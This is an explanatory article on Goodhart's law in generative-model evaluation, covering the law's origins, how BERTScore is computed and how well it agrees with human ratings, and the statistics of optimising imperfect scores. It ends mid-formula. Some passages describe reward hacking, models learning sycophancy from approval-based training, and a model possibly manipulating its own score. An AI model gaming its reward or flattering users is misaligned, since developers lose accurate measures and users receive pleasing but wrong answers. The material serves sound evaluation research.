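# Goodhart's law and the gap between metric scores and user satisfaction in generative models

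## What Goodhart's law says about scores and satisfied users

Goodhart's law, which comes from monetary economics, is the observation that a measure of something people care about tends to stop tracking it once they optimize for the measure. This matters for generative models, AI systems that write text or produce images on request, because developers cannot ask users about every output. Instead, they score outputs automatically and use the scores to train, adjust and choose models. The scores can rise while users like the model no better, or like it less.

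In an invented example, a telephone company runs an assistant that answers customers' written questions. The developers keep 2,000 old questions and the answers experienced staff gave, and a program scores each of the assistant's answers by its similarity to the staff answer. They train the assistant to raise the score, and over three months the average climbs from 0.84 to 0.90. But the staff answers tended to include an apology, a pointer to the account page and an offer of further help. Including those phrases raises the score on almost every question, whereas the one detail that would settle a particular customer's billing dispute raises it only on that question, and a wrong guess at the detail lowers it. Training has therefore pushed the assistant towards the common phrases. Customers find the answers polite and generic, and more of them phone the call centre.

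### Target, proxy and metric

The company's target is answers that satisfy its customers and serve them well. No program can compute that, so the developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity in place of the target. Their proxy is a score from a metric, a rule or program that gives an output a number meant to reflect its quality. The metric compares the output with example answers called references. Here the references are the staff answers, but a reference can also come from another model.

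Human ratings are different from user satisfaction, though the two are easily confused. A human rating is a score from someone the developers ask to judge outputs, usually a paid annotator who had no need of the answer. User satisfaction is how content people are with a model when they use it themselves, both at the time and later. The usability standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018) describes satisfaction in terms of physical, cognitive and emotional responses, and an annotator reading a transcript has to guess at all of the user's responses.

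Annotators often disagree about which system a user would prefer, and when they do, at least one of them is wrong. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators read each of 175 pairs of conversations and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying, or "about the same". They agreed 47.4% of the time. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.189, on a scale where 0 is luck and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 65.1% when ties were excluded, so a clear winner is easier to spot.

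### Where the law comes from

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England around 1970, when the Bank wanted to know whether incomes and interest rates determined how much money people and firms chose to hold. In his memoir, *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) writes that the estimates showed a fairly stable relationship, both for narrow money (M1) and for a broader measure that included interest-bearing deposits (£M3). He adds that the Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct limits on bank lending in 1971, since a stable relationship meant it could manage the money supply through interest rates alone.

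The relationship for broad money broke down within a couple of years. Critics blamed loose monetary policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the reform itself. Banks were now free to compete for large deposits, and they bid interest rates up so far that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money again. Broad money grew for reasons that had little to do with incomes, while M1 stayed close to its equation. Goodhart saw something similar in most developed countries, where the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator. This contrast is telling because a general economic shock ought to have upset the neighbouring measures about as badly.

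At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, Goodhart turned the observation into what the memoir calls a "jocular footnote". He wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Steele (1999) clarifies in *What Is Goodhart's Law?*, a short explainer, that the law is about regularities that are real but depend heavily on the institutions in place when the data were collected, rather than correlations that were spurious all along.

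Donald Campbell, an American social psychologist, had reached a similar conclusion from the evaluation of social programmes. He presented it in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), which began as a paper for a conference in Hungary in May 1974. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) acknowledge in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell arguably has precedence. Campbell held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a schooling experiment in Texarkana, private contractors were paid according to pupils' gains on a test, and they taught the children the answers to items on the final test. Campbell thought the same kind of test might well be a valuable indicator where teachers were teaching for general competence.

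The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was restating an idea from a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin on the history of accountability, and had examinations in mind. The more everyone expects a good examination result, the less useful the result is for distinguishing between students.

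These wordings make different claims. Goodhart's predicts only that a relationship between two quantities will fail. It does not require anyone to cheat, and it leaves open whether the thing people care about gets worse. In Campbell's, the more a number is used to make decisions, the more motive people have to corrupt it and the more its use damages the process it measures. In Texarkana, the teaching suffered as well as the test. Strathern's does not mention degree or explain how the measure fails. Read literally, it is too strong, since a measure can lose some of its value under pressure and still be useful.

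For the telephone company, Goodhart's wording implies that the similarity score will stop predicting which answers customers like, while Campbell's implies that the answers themselves may get worse. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) makes a related mathematical distinction between a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation becomes useless, and a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. The harmful case is often called overoptimisation, which means optimising a proxy past the point where the target begins to fall.

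### The scores developers use

The scores in common use fall into six families.

- Word-overlap metrics count shared wording: BLEU, from machine translation, looks at how many of an output's words and short phrases also occur in the reference, and ROUGE, from summarisation, mainly at how much of the reference's wording turns up in the output.
- Embedding metrics such as BERTScore compare words through the lists of numbers with which a language model represents them in context, so that a synonym can earn almost as much as an exact match.
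- BLEURT and COMET are themselves models, and their developers trained them on human ratings to predict the rating a person would give.
- A reward model learns from people's choices between outputs to predict which output they would prefer.
- An AI judge is a language model that someone prompts to grade an output or to compare two.
- User signals come from the people using the product, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or through what they do and write next.

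The last family is the closest to user satisfaction, but it still takes interpretation. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a study of real programming conversations, treats thanks in a user's next message as a sign of satisfaction and a complaint about an error as a sign that the answer failed. Many users write neither, and they may have got what they needed or given up.

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore all need a reference text, which limits them to questions that somebody has already answered. Reward models and AI judges usually don't need one, which makes them attractive for open-ended chat, but Goodhart's law still applies to them. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an AI judge as another proxy, which can drift towards rewarding fluent writing over a good outcome if nothing ties its verdicts to real results.

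### How a score comes to be optimised

Optimising for a metric means favouring outputs or model versions because they score higher. The most direct way is to use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a program assigns each one a numerical reward, and training makes outputs like the high-reward ones more likely. Over many rounds, the model moves towards whatever earns reward, including things the developers never had in mind.

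*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, precisely defines a misspecified reward. Let *r*\* be the developers' real objective, which nobody can observe, and *r̃* the reward they build from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks. The reward is misspecified whenever *r̃* ranks outputs differently from *r*\*. An error in scale alone doesn't count, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

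Developers also optimise for a metric without using it as a reward. They score candidate training examples and train the model only on the highest-scoring ones. In best-of-n selection, they have a finished model write several answers to one question, say sixteen, and show the user only the highest-scoring one. Or they train several versions of a model and release the one with the best average score. They don't use the score to train any of these versions, so they may believe they use the metric only to measure, but they still select on it with every release.

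Public benchmarks, the shared test sets companies use to compare models, create more ways for scores to diverge from user satisfaction. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper about AI in general, lists training data that contains the test items, selective reporting of results, and tuning towards raters' tastes.

According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the effects of Goodhart's law matter more when a proxy is optimised more heavily. Using a metric to choose the better of two versions involves little optimisation, while running thousands of training updates against it involves a lot.

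### Three gaps between scores and users

Manheim and Garrabrant say that people use the term "Goodhart's law" so broadly that it may have become ambiguous. With generative models, it can refer to at least three different problems, which need different fixes.

A metric may have been inaccurate from the start. Suppose the telephone company's similarity score never matched customers' opinions, even on answers that predate the training. That would explain why the score rose without any gain in satisfaction, and the company would need a better metric. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) found this kind of failure with users of a tool that writes personalised research reports. The researchers matched each output a user disliked with two that the same user liked, one of them chosen for its similar style, and asked four AI judges to predict the user's verdict. Although the judges had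 six worked examples and the same context as the user, they did no better than a rule that always gives the more common answer. Optimisation isn't needed to explain this result, because the judges could not tell what these users wanted.

A judge whose scores are too high can still be useful for comparing systems. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026), three human annotators gave telephone agents user-experience scores between 44% and 56% of the AI judges' scores, in both telecoms and retail. The judges' scores are therefore badly misleading as a measure of how satisfied users are. But a judge that doubled every score would still rank the agents correctly, which is what matters when choosing between versions.

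In the strict sense, Goodhart's law covers only the gap that grows because developers optimise the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, so the two must be related at first. They distinguish four ways this can happen (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial). *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes the usual course in training, in which a high reward goes with real quality early on, but the model later reaches unfamiliar kinds of output where superficial features dominate the score.

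The telephone company could check for this by comparing the similarity score with customers' opinions, both on answers from before the training and on answers from after it. If the score matched their opinions well on the earlier answers but poorly on the later ones, a more accurate metric may only postpone the problem, and the company would also have to limit how hard it optimises or keep asking customers for their opinions.

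In practice the two problems occur together, because selecting on a score also selects for the errors it already contains. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey comparing research on benchmarks and reward models, finds structural similarities between the failures in both but does not claim a single settled cause. A falling correlation between scores and user satisfaction is therefore good evidence of a Goodhart effect only if the users, the questions and the way of asking for opinions have stayed much the same.

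Even a perfect measure of user approval would still leave a gap between what users approve of now and what serves them later. *GAUGE* (2026) studied agents that carry out tasks for simulated users. A panel of three people rated 40 conversations as satisfied, but an automatic check that used no language model found that the agent had failed the task in 23 of them (57.5%). Conversations in general failed at about the same rate, so the panel's approval carried almost no information about success. The result bears only indirectly on real users, because the panel were outside raters and the check covered the task itself, not how anyone fared a month later. But a real customer can similarly leave a chat reassured that a refund is on its way when it is not.

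That customer's approval can be mistaken even if nobody optimises anything, so this gap is not in itself an instance of Goodhart's law. It can become one once developers train on approval. Approval is then the proxy and the customer's lasting benefit is the target, and a model can learn sycophancy, telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

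## How BERTScore works and how well it matches human ratings

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) proposed the embedding metric of the same name for machine translation and image captions. Researchers have since applied it to summaries, medical notes and answers to patients. The formula is short enough to work through by hand, so a reader can see what raises the score and what doesn't affect it.

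### Counting shared words

The older word-overlap metrics count n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words. BLEU measures precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also appear in the reference. It usually takes the geometric mean of the shares for runs of one to four words, and it penalizes very short outputs. ROUGE-N measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that also appear in the output. ROUGE-L instead uses the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, defines ROUGE-L as the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference.

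Zhang and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with the reference "people like foreign cars". The sentence "consumers prefer imported cars" means nearly the same thing but shares one of the reference's four words, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0.25. "People like visiting places abroad" is about something else, yet it shares two words and scores 0.50. BLEU also scores the second sentence higher, as does METEOR, which counts synonyms from a fixed list as matches.

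### From words to a score

BERTScore starts by running both texts through a language model, originally Google's BERT. The model splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a list of numbers, or vector. These vectors, called contextual embeddings, depend on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets one vector next to "river" and another next to "loan". For English, Zhang and colleagues recommend RoBERTa-large, a later model based on BERT.

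The next step compares every token in the reference with every token in the output by cosine similarity. For two vectors *a* and *b*, this is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

s = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Each token then takes its most similar counterpart in the other text. This is greedy matching, and several tokens may take the same counterpart. If the reference has *n* tokens, the output has *m*, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity between reference token *i* and output token *j*, then:

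Recall: R = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ sᵢⱼ

Precision: P = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ sᵢⱼ

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Recall falls when the output omits something in the reference, and precision falls when the output adds something that isn't in the reference. F1 combines the two, and Zhang and colleagues recommend it as the default.

Suppose a customer of the telephone company asks when a refund will come. The staff answer is "refund arrives Friday" and the assistant writes "your refund arrives". With invented similarities, the table might look like this:

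| Reference token | "your" | "refund" | "arrives" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "refund" | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| "arrives" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| "Friday" | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Recall averages the highest number in each row: (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.80. Precision averages the highest number in each column: (0.50 + 0.95 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.78. F1 is 0.79, although the answer leaves out the only thing the customer asked about.

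Suppose the assistant writes "refund arrives Monday" instead. Names of weekdays occur in similar contexts, so "Monday" and "Friday" might have a similarity of 0.85. Recall and precision both become (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.85) / 3 = 0.90. This reply scores higher than the one that gives no day, though a wrong day is probably worse for the customer.

An optional step gives rare words more weight. Each word's weight is its inverse document frequency (idf), which is the negative logarithm of the share of references that contain it. If "refund" appears in half of the company's staff answers, "arrives" in a quarter and "Friday" in an eighth, their weights are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. Recall for "your refund arrives" drops from 0.80 to (0.95 + 2 × 0.90 + 3 × 0.55) / 6 = 0.73, because the missing day now lowers the score more. But rare words are not always the important ones. "Not" is common, so it would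 get little weight even where it reverses the meaning of a sentence. Zhang and colleagues found that weighting helped with image captions but made no consistent difference in translation.

Raw BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow range. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for continuing stories, scored 32 model configurations with both BERTScore and an AI judge. The BERTScores ranged only from 0.80 to 0.91, while the judge's scores ranged from 3.3 to 9.4 out of ten. Zhang and colleagues rescale BERTScores to make them easier to read. They use the average score of a million random pairs of unrelated sentences as a baseline *b*, then replace each score *F* with (F − b) / (1 − b). If the telephone company's scores were raw BERTScores and the baseline were 0.80, its rise from 0.84 to 0.90 would become 0.20 to 0.50. Rescaling would make the gain look five times as large without changing the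 answers or their ranking.

BERTScore is also harder to use on long answers, because many of the models used to compute it read at most 512 tokens. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) notes this problem and switches to a model with a more flexible limit.

### What the formula leaves out

BERTScore's only inputs are the output and the reference. The user's question, the length or tone the user wanted, and any source for checking facts can affect the score only through the reference. For example, if the reference is a staff member's one-line reply, a long output will lose some precision, and the loss will be the same whether the customer wanted a short answer or a detailed one.

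Averaging also means that a single fatal error barely lowers the score. Suppose every token in a 50-token answer to a patient has a perfect match in the reference. If the answer instead gives the wrong dose, and the best match for that token falls from 1.0 to 0.6, precision falls by 0.4 / 50 = 0.008. If it gives the right dose but uses synonyms for five ordinary words, each with a best match of 0.9, precision falls by 5 × 0.1 / 50 = 0.010, so the safe answer scores lower than the dangerous one. The actual numbers would differ somewhat, because changing one word also changes the vectors of the words around it.

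The 2026 review *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* warns that BERTScore may reward plausible but incorrect statements in medical reports.

BERTScore matches human ratings somewhat better when important words get more weight. *Clinical BERTScore* (2023) gave more weight to medical terms when scoring automatic transcripts of speech. Agreement with clinicians' preferences rose from 67.2% to 75.9% on questions where more than half of the clinicians had given the same answer, and from 84.4% to 87.5% where more than four-fifths had. With this weighting, a wrong drug name lowers the score more, but someone has to decide in advance which terms get the extra weight.

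### Stress tests

Researchers can check for such weaknesses by deliberately damaging a good text and seeing whether the score falls. Zhang and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often a true paraphrase scored higher than a false one, where guessing would give 0.5. BERTScore fell from 0.761 on ordinary pairs of questions to 0.685 on these pairs, while BLEU fell from 0.707 to 0.527. BERTScore is therefore more sensitive to word order than BLEU, but it still makes many mistakes.

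He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested metrics on a much wider range of damage to texts, including deleted articles such as "the", negated sentences and irrelevant sentences. The metrics passed most of the tests. But on summaries of news stories, BERTScore's F1 surprisingly did not fall as more words were cut from the end.

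This happened because precision rose as the summaries got shorter, cancelling the fall in recall. He and his colleagues suspect that summaries of the same article tend to be more alike at the start than at the end. For example, if the tokens in the first half of a summary have an average best match of 0.95 and those in the second half 0.75, precision is 0.85. Cutting the second half raises precision to 0.95. If recall falls from 0.85 to 0.77, F1 is still 0.85. The metric passed the same test on single-sentence translations, probably because the two human translations were so alike that missing words were easy to detect.

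He et al. recommend reporting precision and recall alongside F1, or giving recall more weight. But the recall version of BERTScore failed a test in which the output copied the source text. A long copy contains a close match for almost every word in the reference, and recall doesn't penalize the extra words.

These tests used artificial errors in English, and He and colleagues caution against reading too much into them. A metric can have a serious flaw that ordinary outputs rarely expose. BLEU passed all their translation tests, though it agrees less well with human ratings than the newer metrics do.

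Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, used translations with more natural errors. In their first experiment, each German sentence had two good English translations and one or two bad ones. One good translation served as the reference, and the test was whether a metric scored the other above every bad one. BERTScore did so 75.5% of the time and BLEU 36.2%. Guessing would succeed about 38% of the time, since most examples had two bad translations, so BLEU did no better than chance. BERTScore was always right when the bad translation used the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word, but only 42.9% of the time when the error involved small grammatical words. Some of these categories had very few examples.

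Their second experiment is more relevant to Goodhart's law. It compared the raw, faulty output of a translation system with two good translations, a person's corrected version of that output and an independent human translation. With the independent translation as the reference, BERTScore scored the corrected version higher than the raw output at least 97% of the time for every type of error. Hanna and Bojar then made the corrected version the reference and compared the independent translation with the raw output. BERTScore scored the independent translation higher between 44% and 50% of the time, except where the system had left a word untranslated (73%). The raw output shared its wording and style with the reference, which outweighed its errors. BLEU scored the independent translation higher less than 13% of the time for every type of error.

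In a third experiment, on essays by learners of English, sentences with errors left in scored lower on average than the same sentences fully corrected, but only by 0.009 to 0.019, even after rescaling. Differences in style between an independently corrected sentence and the reference can easily lower the score by more than that.

Hanna and Bojar conclude that BERTScore may be better suited to comparing very different systems than to comparing closely related ones or several outputs of one system. But developers make these closer comparisons when they pick the best of several answers or choose between two versions of a model.

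### Agreement with human ratings

Researchers usually validate a metric by checking, on ordinary outputs, whether higher scores go with higher human ratings. The most common measure is Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if scores plotted against ratings fall on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. For rankings, researchers often use Kendall's tau, the share of output pairs that the metric and the human raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.5 means they agree on 75% of pairs.

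Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on 351 systems from the 2016 to 2018 translation contests of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) and 12 systems from an image-captioning contest. For the 2018 translations into English, the correlation between a system's average BERTScore and its average human rating was 0.999 for German, 0.998 for Finnish, close to 0.99 for Czech, Estonian, Russian and Chinese, and 0.499 for Turkish.

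Only five systems translated from Turkish, so a single unusual system can change the correlation a lot. The correlation also varied widely with small changes to the metric, from 0.054 for recall alone to 0.791 for precision alone and 0.826 for F1 with rare words weighted more heavily. Zhang and colleagues also created 10,000 artificial systems by mixing sentences from the real ones. On these, plain F1 reached 0.760, and weighting rare words more heavily lowered it to 0.453. A correlation from five systems, whether as low as the Turkish figure or as high as 0.99, is therefore poor evidence of how well BERTScore works.

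BLEU did nearly as well on whole systems, with correlations of 0.97 or more for translations from every language except Turkish. BERTScore's advantage was clearer on single sentences. For German to English, its tau was 0.550 against BLEU's 0.415, so it ordered about 78% of pairs as the raters did, compared with 71% for BLEU. On translations from the 2019 contest, *DiffScore* (2026) reports lower averages, 0.343 for BERTScore and 0.219 for BLEU. BERTScore is also no longer near the top. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) ranks it between eighth and eighteenth among some thirty translation metrics, depending on the measure.

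For captions, BERTScore's agreement with human ratings depended heavily on the choice of precision, recall or F1. Recall had a correlation of 0.888 with how often people judged a system's captions at least as good as human ones. The correlation was only 0.322 for F1, the recommended default, and slightly negative for precision.

Developers often want to know which system is best, and a metric that correlates highly with human ratings may still not pick it. Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 of the artificial systems at random and checked whether BERTScore and the human raters chose the same winner. They did so 82% of the time for German to English but only 17.5% of the time for Czech to English, even though the Czech to English correlation over the artificial systems was 0.978. That 17.5% is far better than guessing (1%) and slightly better than BLEU (13.4%), but a developer who released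 the top-scoring system would usually not be releasing the one the raters chose.

### Why agreement can vanish among the best systems

The Czech result is less strange than it looks. A correlation over many systems depends heavily on the large differences between good and bad ones, and almost any metric can detect those. In this invented example, people rate six systems out of 100:

| System | Human rating | Metric score |
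|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.90 |
| B | 79 | 0.92 |
| C | 78 | 0.91 |
| D | 77 | 0.93 |
| E | 60 | 0.80 |
| F | 40 | 0.65 |

The correlation is 0.99 over all six systems but −0.80 over the best four, where the metric scores D highest and the raters put it fourth. The metric is useful for rejecting E and F, but a developer choosing among A, B, C and D would do better to ignore it.

Something similar happened in the 2019 WMT contest. For seven of the 18 language pairs, the correlation with human ratings shrank as the organisers narrowed the comparison to the best systems, and with only four left it was near zero or negative. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, argue that this does not establish that metrics cannot judge high-quality translations. They moved a window of four systems along the ranking from worst to best and found unstable correlations at every level of quality.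 From German to English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four.

They attribute this to the small number of systems, since there are only four and they may be almost equally good. If the differences between human ratings are due to chance, no metric can be expected to reproduce them. In the invented example, the raters might well put D first if they repeated the ratings. The loss of correlation is therefore weaker evidence against a metric than it first appears, but a developer still has no reliable way to choose among the systems.

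Mathur and colleagues were more worried about outliers, systems much better or worse than the rest. YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the original text instead of a reference, had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings of 20-odd English-to-German systems, but −0.01 without two outliers. YiSi-1, a close relative of BERTScore, compares translations with a reference through BERT embeddings. Its correlation fell only from 0.99 to 0.92, while BLEU's fell from 0.97 to 0.81, so the outliers had hidden a real difference between the metrics.

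They also examined 1,362 pairs of systems, since researchers mostly use metrics to decide which of two systems is better. When BLEU showed a statistically significant difference of up to three points, human raters found no significant difference in more than half of the cases. YiSi-1 made fewer mistakes, but each of the five metrics they compared shared more than half of its mistakes with all the others. This limits how much a developer can gain by following the advice of He and colleagues to combine metrics so that one covers another's blind spots.

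### Clinicians' ratings and the newest studies

Even a well-measured correlation may not carry over to another task. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, reviewed how researchers had validated metrics and found that correlations varied with the dataset, the reference, the quality of the systems and the expertise of the raters. The papers that introduced the metrics generally reported good agreement with human ratings, but they used different tasks and statistics, so their figures can't be used to determine which metric is better. Oliva and colleagues also cite a study of news summaries in which people preferred summaries by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, but reference-based metrics ranked them lower than those of other systems.

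In *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026) collected answers from 28 systems to 100 patients' questions about their hospital stays. Three medical students judged whether each of the 2,800 answers addressed the question. With clinicians' answers as references, BERTScore's ranking of the systems had a tau of 0.56 with the students' ranking, the highest of all the metrics. This means that BERTScore ordered about 78% of pairs of systems the same way the students did.

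The correlation turned negative when Soni and Demner-Fushman instead used the patient's question and the relevant sentences from the medical notes as the reference. The answers that the students rated lowest tended to rephrase the notes without addressing the question, which may explain the negative correlation. Earlier work on notes of medical consultations also found that the choice of reference matters. *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022) counted BERTScore among the three most suitable of 18 metrics, alongside METEOR and a simple count of changed characters, but every metric's results shifted with the choice of human reference. In *Consultation Checklists* (2022), replacing one clinician's note with a standardised checklist raised BERTScore's rank correlation with human judgments by 20.5%.

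BERTScore usually agrees less with human ratings on single answers than on averages for whole systems, because averaging partly cancels out errors in individual scores. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (2026) found a rank correlation with physicians' scores of 0.406 for BERTScore and 0.758 for GPT-4 as a judge using the same reference answers. *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics* (2024) tested metrics on AI-generated diagnoses and found none with a rank correlation with human ratings above 0.185, and none significantly better than ROUGE-L. *MedHELM* (2025), a broad set of medical tests for language models, reports BERTScore only as a secondary measure because of its limited agreement with clinical judgment.

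*Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (2025), a pilot study, also found weak correlations with expert scores, though BERTScore's was stronger than the others. The paper's explanation is that an expert can judge a summary without a reference, whereas these metrics compare it with just one of many acceptable summaries.

Expert ratings are also an imperfect standard. In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026) had nine physicians in Switzerland rate notes from five model set-ups. A small model that the researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) on the hospital's own notes came first on both BERTScore and the physicians' ratings. But the physicians agreed poorly with one another (0.326 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and the model's lead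 in their ratings was largest on qualities such as organisation and a natural tone. A model that has learned a hospital's style will write notes that resemble the reference notes and read well to physicians, so the two measures may agree for reasons that have little to do with medical accuracy.

Outside modern medicine, results are mixed. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared metrics on translations of Galen, the ancient Greek physician. BERTScore had a correlation of 0.75 with human scores, compared with 0.34 for ROUGE-L and 0.32 for BLEURT. But the researchers warn that such figures depend on how widely translation quality varies, and two of the passages had gone catastrophically wrong. In German law, *BenGER* (2026) found correlations of about 0.7 between simple word overlap and human grades, but only 0.32 for a metric that represents each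 whole sentence by one vector. BERTScore matches individual tokens instead, but the result shows that embeddings don't always improve on counting words. Legal answers may have to use particular terms, in which case a synonym deserves less credit. The graders also used the same model solutions as the metrics, which would raise the agreement for any measure of similarity.

### Outputs that nobody had optimised for BERTScore

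All these agreement studies collect outputs, score them and compare the scores with people's ratings. The 2019 validation used translation systems from 2016 to 2018, before BERTScore existed, so nobody could have optimised their outputs for it. Burn and colleagues trained their winning model to imitate the hospital's notes and did not reward it for a high BERTScore.

Such studies suggest that higher-scoring outputs tend to be better among outputs like those sampled, but not that raising the score will improve a model. Training a model to raise its score can produce outputs unlike any in the sample, including truncated summaries and copied source text that exploit the weaknesses He and colleagues found. Such outputs may ordinarily be too rare to affect a correlation.

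Translation researchers had relied on BLEU for years while developing their systems, but they had not used BERTScore before its 2019 validation. Some of BERTScore's advantage over BLEU may come from this difference, and the validation can't separate that effect from the advantage of a better formula.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless recommended BERTScore for use during development, such as deciding when to stop training. They also noted that the formula is differentiable, which means a developer can calculate how to adjust a model to raise its score, and so train on the score directly. One team had already used BERTScore to train a summarisation system in 2019.

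## Theory of why optimising an imperfect score widens the gap

The effect of optimising a metric depends less on how well the metric agrees with human ratings of ordinary outputs than on its errors at the highest scores and on what it leaves out. Researchers have analysed several simplified cases mathematically, and in some of them further optimising an imperfect score always improves quality.

### Four ways a score and its target separate

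Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish their four variants by what breaks the link between a proxy and its target. The regressional variant occurs with any inexact metric, because selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose the telephone company's assistant writes sixteen answers to an old question, and the developers keep the one most similar to the staff answer as a training example. That answer is probably good, but it probably also happens to share the staff member's phrasing, so its score overstates its quality.

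In the extremal variant, optimisation reaches kinds of output for which the score no longer tracks quality as it did before. Similarity to the staff answer may track quality well among ordinary answers but fail for an output that pastes in the whole help page, much as copied source text received undeservedly high scores on the recall version of BERTScore. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems with AI agents, relates the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range.

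The causal variant arises when optimisation changes a feature that correlates with quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher. Optimising for that score then produces longer answers that are no more informative.

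The adversarial variant needs another party with different goals. Suppose the telephone company buys its assistant from a supplier and pays according to the similarity score. The supplier could get the 2,000 test questions and train on the staff answers, which would raise the payment without helping customers who ask anything new. A model could in principle manipulate its own score too, but according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the models in its 2022 experiments were too weak to do that.

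### Selection when errors are normal

The regressional effect is simple enough to calculate. Let an output's score *S* be its quality *Q* plus an error *E*:

S = Q + E

Suppose *Q* and *E* are independent and normally distributed. Let *r* be the correlation between score and quality over all outputs. If an output's score is *k* standard deviations above average, its expected quality is *r* × *k* standard deviations above average.

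In best-of-n selection, the winner's score is on average *m(n)* standard deviations above the mean, where *m(n)* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected gains, each in its own standard deviations, are therefore:

Score: m(n)

Quality: r × m(n)

With a correlation of 0.6, the gains are:

| Candidates (*n*) | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gap |
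|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.41 | 0.94 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.70 | 1.13 |

Quality keeps rising even as the gap widens. Choosing the best of 16 outputs with this score achieves 60% of what a perfect score would.

The exaggeration is larger when measured in the score's own points. A correlation of 0.6 means that quality accounts for 36% of the variance in scores (r²) and error for the other 64%, and the winner's lead divides in the same proportions. If the winner scores ten points above average, the developers should expect it to be only 3.6 points better than average. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

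The score also becomes a poor guide to which of the top outputs is best. Under the same assumptions, its correlation with quality falls from 0.6 over all outputs to 0.29 in the top tenth by score and 0.23 in the top hundredth. Average quality still rises, to 1.05 standard deviations above the overall mean in the top tenth and 1.60 in the top hundredth. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that this correlation approaches zero as selection tightens, though extremely slowly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls the outcome "benign" because quality keeps rising. A metric can therefore have a near-zero correlation with quality among the best translation systems, as in the 2019 WMT contest, and still improve quality when developers optimise for it.

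Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that error is independent of quality. Let quality have variance *a*, error variance *b*, and let their covariance be *c*. If the two are jointly normal, the expected quality of outputs that score above a high threshold *t* is approximately:

t × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

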